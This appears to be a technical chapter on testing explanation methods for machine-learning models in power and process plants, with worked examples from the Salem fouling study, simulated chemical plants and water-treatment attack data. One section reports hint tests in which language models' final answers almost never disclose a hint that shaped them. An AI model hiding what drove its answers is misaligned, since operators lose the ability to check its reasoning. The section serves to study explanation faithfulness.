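At Salem, a verifier could in principle prove that small changes in the readings never change a fouling model's diagnosis, and that the model's score never falls when the water's temperature rise increases. Both proofs could hold even if the model had partly learned to recognise winter rather than fouling, and only further plant data could show whether it had.

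## Tests of explanation methods where the right answer is known

Explanations of a model trained on real plant data cannot be checked against a known right answer, because no one knows exactly how the model reached its outputs. Researchers who test explanation methods therefore construct cases in which they know at least part of the right answer. They may erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes, delete the inputs the explanation ranks highest, or create artificial data in which they determine the cause. Most of these tests use images, where an attribution gives every pixel a number and software displays the numbers as a heat map. The tests are therefore more relevant to weld inspection than to pump diagnosis, although similar tests now exist for data that resemble sensor readings.

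### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a minimal requirement: an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model loses what it learned. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute explanations for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the fitted weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the explanations again.
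3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new explanations are to the originals.

A second version shuffles the training labels instead. The network then memorises wrong answers, and its explanations should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) and GradCAM, which takes slopes at a late layer of the network, both changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. Its heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model. A weld inspector would probably find such a map convincing if it highlighted the outline of a crack.

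Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring the signs, the ranking stayed similar to the original through much of the randomisation. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. The method in effect multiplies slopes by inputs, and the inputs can dominate the product. For example, if a weighted sum combines a temperature rise of 16 °F and a motor current of 245 amps, and both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the current has the larger product about 96% of the time because its reading is a larger number. Rescaling the inputs removes this effect, but the bright and dark areas of an image still show through in the attributions.

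A method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding out what a model has learned, but passing does not show that a method is suitable. A program that printed a random ranking, using the model's weights as the random seed, would pass easily. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and reports that every method's map collapsed once the whole network was random. It treats this result as necessary for trusting the maps but not as proof that they are scientifically valid.

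Recent results also depend heavily on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. If one map scores three patches 5, 6 and 5 and another scores them 6, 5 and 5, their cosine similarity is 0.99, although a different patch scores highest in each. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar conflict for its own method after randomising the last three layers of a network. Two measures of similarity stayed at about 0.99 and 1.00, while a third fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

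The order of randomisation also matters. For the fourth layer of a network, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation between old and new maps of 0.92 when only that layer was randomised, 0.02 when randomisation worked down from the top and −0.18 when it worked up from the bottom. Tests also need a convention for blank maps, because LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way of approximating SHAP) can give every part of the image the same value on a fully random network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts such a map as having zero similarity to the original.

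The choice of images can reverse the test result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A supplier's statement that a method "passed the sanity check" therefore means little unless it specifies the images, layers and similarity measure used.

### Removing inputs and retraining

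If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs a model relies on, deleting them should make the model less accurate. Researchers first tested this by blanking out the highest-ranked pixels and running the same model again. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this test is seriously flawed, since accuracy can fall largely because the model has never seen pictures altered in this way. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

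ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by estimated importance and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains five networks from scratch at each level. Accuracy should fall faster with a better explanation method, and ROAR compares this fall with the one caused by replacing pixels at random.

On three large image collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion. The gradient had passed the randomisation test, so a method can depend on the model's weights and still rank pixels poorly by this measure. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random deletion. Both compute the explanation for 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared values.

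Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, and that accuracy may not fall until all the inputs carrying the same information are removed. Both points matter for plants, where many sensors duplicate each other. Suppose a model relies only on the inner of two bearing-temperature sensors, and an explanation correctly says so. If the inner sensor is removed and the model is retrained, the new model learns to use the outer one. Accuracy then barely falls, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score.

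Another weakness of ROAR is that its score depends on the shape of the deleted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished heat maps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the picture, so it cannot add information about how the model works, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after half the pixels were deleted at scattered random positions, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neighbouring pixels largely make up for the loss of a scattered pixel, but not for the loss of the middle of a large rectangle. Neighbouring samples of a vibration signal also resemble each other, so the same bias probably affects tests on sensor data.

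Song and colleagues also give a proof with two yes-or-no readings, the first identical to the fault and the second irrelevant to it. One explanation names the reading a model relied on, which is the first in half the cases and the second in the other half. After the named reading is deleted, a retrained model can still reach 75% accuracy. A rule that always names the first reading lowers retrained accuracy to 50%, which is a better ROAR score, even though the rule contains no information about any model.

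Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many studies still delete inputs without retraining the model. They remove inputs in order of importance and track the output (the deletion score), or start from a blank input and restore them in the same order (the insertion score). Both scores need a replacement value for each missing input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods strongly depends on which value is chosen. An invented fouling score shows why. It adds 0.2 for each °F of temperature rise and 0.02 for each amp of motor current, and the readings are 16 °F and 245 amps.

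| Input removed | Fall in score if zero replaces it | Fall in score if a healthy value replaces it (14 °F, 231 amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Motor current | 4.9 | 0.28 |

An explanation that ranks the pump's current first scores higher than the alternative when the test replaces inputs with zeros, but lower when it replaces them with healthy values. Healthy values are clearly the better choice for plant data, because a running pump never draws zero amps. The right replacement is much less obvious for a photograph of a weld.

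### Planting the cause in artificial data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated pictures in which they knew which parts carried information about the class. Each data set has 40,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. In the simplest problem, one class has a T-shaped figure near the top left and the other has an L-shaped figure near the bottom right, both over random noise. In the second, the shapes multiply the background instead of adding to it, and in the third, their position and rotation vary between pictures. In the fourth, every picture contains both shapes. One class has both shapes brighter or both darker than the background, and the other has one brighter and one darker.

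The researchers trained three kinds of model to at least 80% accuracy and ran 16 explanation methods on them. Only the shapes determine the class, so importance assigned anywhere else counts as a false positive. One score is the share of all importance that falls on the shapes, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they scored four maps made without a model, including the outputs of two edge filters and random numbers.

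No method was best in every test. Most did worse when Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other, as they do in real photographs. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly every method on the moving shapes and on the problem with both shapes in every picture. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the moving shapes, which they had to make unusually prominent before the models could learn them. They also found that models with similar accuracy could have very different explanations.

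The planted answer shows where the information is, but the model may use only part of it. A network might recognise the T by its crossbar alone, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only the crossbar. Clark and colleagues chose scores that penalise such omissions lightly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the right answer differently, by changing parts of the input and observing what the model does. The resulting answer reflects the model's behaviour more closely, but it cannot show that the model has learned the wrong thing.

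Newer tools put known causes into artificial data that is closer to plant data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is software that generates a background signal, adds a distinctive feature in a known time window and records that window as the right answer. An engineer could use it to add a short surge to an artificial motor-current record and check whether an explanation points to the surge. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) does something similar for forecasts, with four channels of 96 past values each. Because the generator determines which parts of the input drive the forecast, an evaluator can score an explanation without deleting values or choosing replacements.

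Finding planted causes shows only that an explanation method works on artificial data. A surge that an engineer creates is usually simpler than one caused by debris, and real faults affect several sensors at once.

### A sensor that measures only noise

Smoothed backgrounds cause trouble because a model can use one part of a picture to cancel noise in another. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse this effect with two inputs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, following an example from Haufe and others (2014). For a plant equivalent, suppose sensor A, on a pump, picks up a fault signal plus vibration from the floor, while sensor B, on the floor, picks up only the vibration. The fault signal is +1 for a faulty pump and −1 for a healthy one, and the floor vibration is measured as a deviation from its average.

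| Pump | Floor vibration | Sensor A | Sensor B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Healthy | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Faulty | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Healthy | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The best model is A − B, which is always right. A alone is right about 69% of the time if the floor vibration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. B alone is useless, because its reading does not depend on whether the pump is faulty. Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor, because it improves accuracy when combined with another input despite carrying no information about the fault by itself.

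If SHAP fills in each unknown reading independently, it gives A a share of +3.5 and B a share of −2.5 for the first row. A pump fault is equally likely whatever B reads, but a maintenance engineer would probably conclude from B's negative share that strong floor vibration is evidence against a fault.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this attribution as wrong for most purposes people have in mind. An expert who knows that the floor has nothing to do with the fault might reject a perfect model after seeing the chart, and a less experienced colleague might send someone to inspect the floor. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with what the model predicts. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other popular methods do not meet this requirement.

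The opposite answer is that any faithful explanation has to credit B. If B drifts and shows 5 instead of 2.5 in the first row, A − B becomes −1.5 and the model reports a faulty pump as healthy. Maintenance staff need to know that the diagnosis depends on B. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision, which B has, and a statistical relation to the target, which B lacks.

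Both answers are right, but about different claims, and readers will infer which claim is meant from the wording on the display. Haufe and colleagues point out, for a closely related example, that a real change in the noise affects both inputs and cancels out, so the model's output doesn't change. The diagnosis therefore depends on sensor B's reading but not on the floor's vibration. Labelling the bar "floor vibration" would mislead readers, whereas "sensor B reading" would be accurate.

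The example also shows why tests can contradict each other. Deleting B and retraining lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, so a removal test would support giving B a large share, but a test with planted causes would count that share as a false positive.

One way to give B zero is to score each input by its covariance with the model's output, which in this example is 1 for A and 0 for B. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that judging inputs one at a time also gives zero to inputs that matter only in combination. If a fault shows up only when two switches disagree, each switch alone may carry no information about the fault, even though the two together determine it. Determining whether an input is a noise sensor or half of such a pair requires knowledge of how the plant produces the readings, which the fitted model does not provide.

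### Agreement between methods

When the right explanation isn't known, engineers often run several methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

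Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Four compare the top-ranked inputs of two explanations by whether they are the same inputs, have the same ranks, have the same signs, or match on both rank and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs. For the Salem fouling models, SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top two inputs, so their agreement on the first measure is 0.5.

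They applied the measures to six explanation methods, and the results varied greatly with the kind of data:

- On criminal-risk records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for at least some predictions.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, was 0.001.

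Krishna and colleagues then showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Some disagreement between explanations is noise within a single method. LIME draws new random variations of the input on each run, so its explanations of the same prediction can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation between random seeds and uses it as a baseline for judging larger differences. A plant could easily do the same by running LIME 20 times on one alarm before comparing it with other methods.

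Agreement between methods is weak evidence of correctness, because they can share the same fault. In the floor sensor example, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give B a substantial share, so an engineer cannot use their agreement to judge whether B is a sign of the fault. Developers can also train a model to increase agreement between explainers, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this. If a supplier has done so, the agreement cannot serve as independent confirmation. More generally, people can deliberately make attributions misleading.

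### Testing the faithfulness scores

A supplier claiming that an explanation is faithful can choose from many metrics. The weight-randomisation test is number 34 in the catalogue of metrics in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Later work has compared how different metrics rank the same explanations.

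*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three common definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. Infidelity measures how poorly the attributions predict changes in the output. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the inputs the explanation names are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when those inputs are removed, so a large fall is good.

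The last two conflict even in a small alarm model. The model adds 0.6 to its score if either or both of two bearing sensors read high, and 0.4 if the motor current is high. In this case all three are high, so the score is 1. One explanation names the first bearing sensor, and another names the motor current.

| Explanation | Score with only the named input | Fall (sufficiency) | Score without the named input | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
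|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bearing sensor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Motor current | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency favours the bearing sensor, while comprehensiveness favours the motor current. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the second bearing sensor can stand in for the first, and the two definitions treat such a substitute differently. Plants install duplicate sensors on purpose, so such conflicts are likely to be common there.

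*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how far scores agree. It built a predictor from each method's explanations, tested the predictor on new data and ranked four explanation methods by the result. Across 1,040 combinations of data set, model and data split, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.45 with the ranking from an established faithfulness score and 0.43 with the ranking from infidelity. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that both scores rank the same method first, but the method ranked second by one score is ranked last by the other. Faithfulness scores therefore rank methods more consistently than chance, but not consistently enough for a buyer to rely on a single score.

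Alongside its score, the same work reports how well any sum of separate contributions could describe the model. If even the best sum describes it poorly, as may happen when much of an alarm comes from two sensors in combination, changing the explanation method will not help.

Developers can also optimise explanations directly for a test score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with the insertion and deletion scores, and tests the explanations with two replacement values because the choice of value affects the result. A high score on the optimised measure shows that the optimisation worked, but showing that the explanation describes the model better requires a different test.

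The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness score, at least one stability score and the known failure modes that apply. This would be more informative than most suppliers' brochures, but when scores conflict, a supplier could report only the most favourable ones. A plant would do better to name the scores and the replacement values in its specification before any supplier runs the tests.

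### The reasons a language model states

Developers now propose language models as advisers to plant staff, and these models can write out reasons for their advice. The reasons usually read well and so seem plausible, but a separate test is needed to show whether they drove the answer. Researchers test this by introducing a known cause for the answer, much as Clark and colleagues planted shapes.

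In the usual design, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, notes the answer, and then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a randomly chosen option, right or wrong, other than the model's original answer. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a plant test, the hint could be a remark by the shift supervisor that the condenser is probably to blame.

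Many recent models write a long working text, or thinking trace, before the answer that the user reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted mentions of the hint in each place for three models:

| Model | Thinking traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An operator who saw only the answer would almost never learn that the hint had influenced it. If the supplier also withholds the trace, nobody at the plant can check. Explanations were less faithful when the hint applied social pressure than when it invited the model to break a rule. This is worrying for a control room where a senior person may already have given an opinion.

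These percentages depend on the grading method. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judged 69.7% of the explanations faithful overall, while a combination of keyword rules and another model judged 82.6% faithful. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with people.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, the supervisor's remark might lead a model to give more weight to the temperature rise, and the text might then correctly report that the temperature rise decided the matter. That explanation would be incomplete but not false, though an investigator would still want to know about the remark. A mention can also mislead, because a model may bring up the hint only in a final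 check after reaching its answer some other way. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for the hint's influence by rerunning the model many times from different points in its reasoning and tracking where the hint shifts the distribution of answers.

Counting only the mentions has another flaw, since a model that mentioned every remark in its prompt would appear perfectly honest. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses the correlation between whether an inserted remark changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a remark changes 40 answers out of 100, and the explanation mentions it in 30 of those 40 cases and in 15 of the other 60. The correlation is 0.49. Mentioning remarks indiscriminately would not raise the correlation, because it would not separate the remarks that changed the answer from those that did not.

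*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that current tests suit the explanations models give of their own decisions at all, partly because asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed what models reported about their own state, even though the state itself stayed the same. An operator should therefore not treat a model's statement that it is uncertain as an instrument reading.

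A plant that wants to rely on a model's written reasons can run hint tests with its own procedures and alarm lists, which would be more informative than results on general-knowledge questions. These tests cover only the influences that someone thinks to insert. Testers would probably think to include a supervisor's remark, but they might miss an out-of-date maintenance note or the order of the alarms on the screen, which could sway the answer just as much.

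## Tests on plant data and simulators

Plant records contain gaps, drifts and coincidences that artificial data lack, but nobody set the causes of the faults in advance, and even the recorded diagnosis may be wrong. Simulators and test rigs are usually more realistic than artificial data, and their faults have better-known causes than those in plant records. An experimenter who jams a valve on purpose knows which valve is at fault, but not necessarily which readings a good explanation should include.

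### The fouling study at Salem

Agarwal and colleagues used hourly records from Salem covering 2009 to January 2021. Their models took five inputs: the water's temperature rise, the pump motor's current, and the temperatures of the motor's winding, inboard bearing and outboard bearing. Inlet pressure is another main symptom, but staff measured it by hand, too rarely for the models to use. The team filled long gaps in the records with a moving average over 500 to 700 hours, or three to four weeks. These filled-in values reflect the season but would hide most signs of fouling that began a few days earlier.

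*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to this work, confirms that the cooling system is not safety-related, although the unit has to shut down if more than half of its six pumps are unavailable. Good results at Salem would therefore not by themselves support using a similar model on safety equipment.

The team tested an XGBoost model on pump 13B. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The model was correct on 91.4% of its training samples and 89.3% of the samples from 13B. The small gap suggests that what it learned carries over to other pumps at Salem.

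However, pump 13B is not fully independent of the training data. It draws from the same river in the same weather as the pumps in the training set, which include its neighbour 13A. Agarwal and colleagues also state that the outlet temperature combines water from several pumps. If so, part of 13B's most important input had already appeared in training. But Walker and colleagues describe each Salem waterbox as having its own pump, so the pipework needs to be checked.

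In the detailed results, the model correctly identifies 92% of fouled readings and 91% of healthy ones. Overall accuracy must lie between those two figures, so they cannot describe the test that gave 89.3%. They probably come from the training data, since they fit the 91.4% accuracy reported there.

### One reading with an input missing

Measurements at Salem sometimes go missing for days or weeks, so the team checked how the model copes. They took the February 2018 reading used earlier to explain SHAP, which the model classed as fouled, and hid one input at a time. They describe the model's score as a logit, a quantity that the logistic formula converts into a probability:

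p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Missing input | Score | Probability in the study | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Motor current | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Temperature rise | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The last two columns should match, but they don't. Shifting or rescaling the scores by a fixed amount does not reproduce all three of the study's probabilities, and the study does not explain the difference. The cause could be an extra adjustment step, a different version of the model or a copying error. Both columns give the same diagnosis, but if a plant set its alarm at 0.9, the complete reading would trigger it under only one of them. Verification should resolve this kind of mismatch, and anyone with the stored model could probably do so in an afternoon.

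The fall from 1.80 to 0.57 is good evidence that this output depends on the temperature rise, because it comes from running the model and not from an attribution. Without the temperature rise, the score is close to the model's average of 0.504. The model still reports fouling, because any score above zero counts as fouled, including the average. If the temperature sensor failed, staff could receive a fouling warning based on very little evidence.

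### Bearing temperature and the season

For two other Salem models, a neural network and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), SHAP ranked the outboard bearing temperature second among the inputs, while LIME ranked the motor current second. The rankings alone do not show which of the two inputs these models rely on more.

Retraining with different inputs gives an assessor more to work with. These are the random forest's average accuracies on periods held back from training:

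| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five | 83.8% |
| All except the temperature rise | 83.4% |
| Temperature rise and motor current | 80.1% |
| Temperature rise, motor current and outboard bearing temperature | 85.5% |

SHAP and LIME both rank the temperature rise far above the other four inputs, yet a forest retrained without it scores only 0.4 percentage points lower, well within the variation between runs. The attributions describe the original model, which used the temperature rise, while the retrained forest shows that the other four inputs can almost replace it. The high attributions therefore do not mean that the temperature rise is necessary for diagnosing fouling in these data.

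XGBoost behaves similarly on pump 13B, which was not in its training data. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms, was 0.88 after retraining without the temperature rise but 0.82 without the outboard bearing temperature. Agarwal and colleagues call the loss of the temperature rise significant and the loss of the bearing temperature marginal. That fits the training scores (0.83 and 0.91, respectively), but the order is reversed on pump 13B.

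The models had most likely learned the season, as Agarwal and colleagues suspect. The season makes the bearing temperature statistically associated with fouling, unlike the floor sensor in the earlier noise example. The bearing temperature would therefore pass a rule that accepts only inputs associated with fouling, even though it may reveal nothing about the waterbox.

A plant could test this by scoring the model separately on winter and summer readings, because a model that had learned only the season would do no better than guessing within a single season. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding air temperature as an input, which would make any reliance on the season easier to see. The follow-up study gave its models the week of the year, which makes the dependence visible but does not remove it. Training a model on the week alone would show how much of the accuracy could come from the time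 of year.

### Accuracy against explainability

Many writers on machine learning hold that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. If so, a plant that insists on an explainable model will miss more faults. Walker and colleagues tested this at Salem with six types of model, trying 1,000 combinations of settings for each. They trained on five pairs of pumps and tested on the sixth, a stricter separation than holding out one pump. They measured recall, the share of fouled readings that a model detects, and varied the ratio of healthy to fouled readings.

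| Model | Median recall, equal numbers | Two healthy per fouled | Five healthy per fouled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian Bayes | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

With equal numbers of healthy and fouled readings, the decision tree, which anyone can follow from top to bottom, did as well as the neural network. Larger neural networks also did no better than smaller ones. The study's summary nevertheless calls the trade-off between interpretability and performance "inherent". With five healthy readings for each fouled one, which is closer to the plant's records, the two complex models did clearly better.

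The decision tree's recall may have fallen to zero partly because of its settings. The search let a tree split a group of readings only if the group held a minimum share of the training data, set between 10% and 50%. Fouled readings make up only a sixth of the data in the last column, so separating them would often be difficult under these limits. Relaxing the limits might restore the recall, but it would also produce bigger trees that are harder to read.

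Recall is a poor basis for either conclusion because it does not count false alarms. Walker and colleagues chose it partly to reduce false alarms, but a program that reported fouling every hour would score a perfect 1.00. They also selected settings for high recall, so nothing in the search discouraged false alarms. Given 100 fouled and 500 healthy readings, a model that caught 98% of the fouled ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy ones would raise 98 correct alarms and 50 false ones. With that many false alarms, a maintenance crew might soon stop responding.

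Walker and colleagues report using 46,289 fouled readings, but their counts for the six pairs of pumps add up to 14,113. They took their explainability ratings for the models from an earlier survey rather than measuring explainability themselves. The experiment therefore compares the accuracy of models already labelled simple or complex and does not test whether anyone at Salem could understand them.

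### Known faults in a simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 variables that the control system can adjust. Researchers can switch on any of 20 disturbances, such as a sticking valve or a change in the feed, so they know what went wrong and when.

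Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a neural network trained to identify these faults. They averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began. In fault 11, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system varies at random. Both methods picked out the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor and the cooling water flow. This makes physical sense, because the control system changes the flow to keep the reactor temperature steady.

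The methods disagreed on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. For fault 8, a random change in the composition of a feed stream, SHAP ranked compressor work first and Integrated Gradients ranked the reactor's outlet cooling water first. Gravanis and colleagues prefer the SHAP result because the variables it identified moved further from their normal values. They reason that the control system absorbs disturbances before they reach distant parts of the plant, so large deviations should lie close to the cause.

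That argument concerns the plant, not the network. A short program could rank variables by their deviation without using the network, so agreement with such a ranking does not show that SHAP describes the network faithfully. Neither method gave much weight to the measurements of components A, B and C in the reactor feed, which are the most direct evidence of a composition change. The highest normalised score for any of them was 0.43, while each method's top-ranked variable scored above 5.

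*ABIGX* (2023) explicitly lists the correct variables for 14 of the faults before comparing explanations. For fault 6, the loss of feed A, the list contains the flow of A and the position of its valve. For fault 14, a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system, it contains the reactor temperature, the outlet cooling water temperature and the cooling water flow. Both methods gave these same three variables for fault 11. An explanation could therefore match the list perfectly and still leave staff unsure whether to repair a valve or find out why the cooling water is warm. One response is to add information about cause and effect, as *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) does on the same simulated plant.

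### Counting hits on manipulated equipment

Security researchers have gone further in scoring explanations because they know which component an attacker manipulated. Many use records from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore where researchers staged attacks on sensors, pumps and valves. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) uses two scores. The first is how often the manipulated component is among the top few that the explanation names. The second is the component's average rank divided by the number of components, so 0.2 means that its average position is a fifth of the way down the list.

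Both scores cover only the attacks that a model detected. In the same work, one detector found 33 of the 41 attacks and another found 34. If explanations identified the right component for 60% of 33 detected attacks, staff would have the right component for about 20 of the 41 attacks, or roughly half. A supplier who quoted 60% would be leaving out the attacks that the detector missed.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives individual results for 24 SWaT attacks. In seven attacks, the method's top three components included every manipulated component. In another seven they included some, and in the remaining ten they included none. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, so a random list of three would include any given component about 6% of the time. The method clearly finds useful information, but a technician who followed it would start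 in the wrong place in ten of the 24 cases. The choice of score also matters, because a separate time-based score was 0.774 for one of those ten attacks, which could be mistaken for a success.

A miss can still be informative. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts Shapley values to time series and compares the result with ordinary SHAP, both by component and by stage of the treatment process. Three of its attacks show the difference:

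| Manipulated component | First choice of ShaTS | First choice of SHAP | Manipulated stage | Stage chosen by ShaTS | Stage chosen by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve MV101 | Level sensor LIT101 | Flow sensor FIT101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump P102 | P102 | P102 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve MV504 | Pressure sensor PIT502 | Flow sensor FIT101 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, both methods miss the valve but identify an instrument that reacts when the valve lets water into a tank. Someone checking the tank would probably find the valve soon. In the third row, SHAP points to the opposite end of the plant. A buyer has to decide before the test whether an explanation must identify the right component or only the right stage, because it can get the stage right and the component wrong.

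Nuclear examples are rarer. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) tests its method on reactor data in which some signals, including neutron counts, were falsified. The false signals made negative contributions to the model's error, while the genuine ones contributed almost nothing. This pattern comes from inspecting charts. Counting correct identifications on new data would provide stronger evidence.

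All these results come from a limited set of attacks, and an explanation method may do well on some kinds and badly on others. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a study of industrial control systems, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) modified a chemical plant simulator to produce more than 200 attacks, ran eight attribution methods on them, and analysed which properties of an attack affect the accuracy of its explanation. A plant with a good simulator could do the same for its own faults, varying their size, their speed and the component affected.

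Finding the right sensor does not identify the cause, as Salem's bearing temperature shows. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the cause, using a simulation where the researchers know whether wear, weather or an attacker moved the readings. The model detected every attack at the main site, typically within two hours, but at the moment of the alarm it labelled 58% of them as equipment faults or weather. Under the study's assumed losses, staff would have done better to ignore the labels and treat every alarm as serious (a loss of 4.28) than to act on the most likely label (8.80).

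### Simulated loss-of-coolant accidents

Operators cannot break a reactor's cooling pipes to collect training data, so models for severe accidents have to learn mostly from simulators. Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, used public data from PCTRAN, a reactor simulator that runs on a personal computer. The data cover pipe breaks from 1% to 100% of full size. Their neural networks use ten inputs, such as coolant pressure and steam generator pressure, to classify a break as small, medium or large and to predict the peak temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

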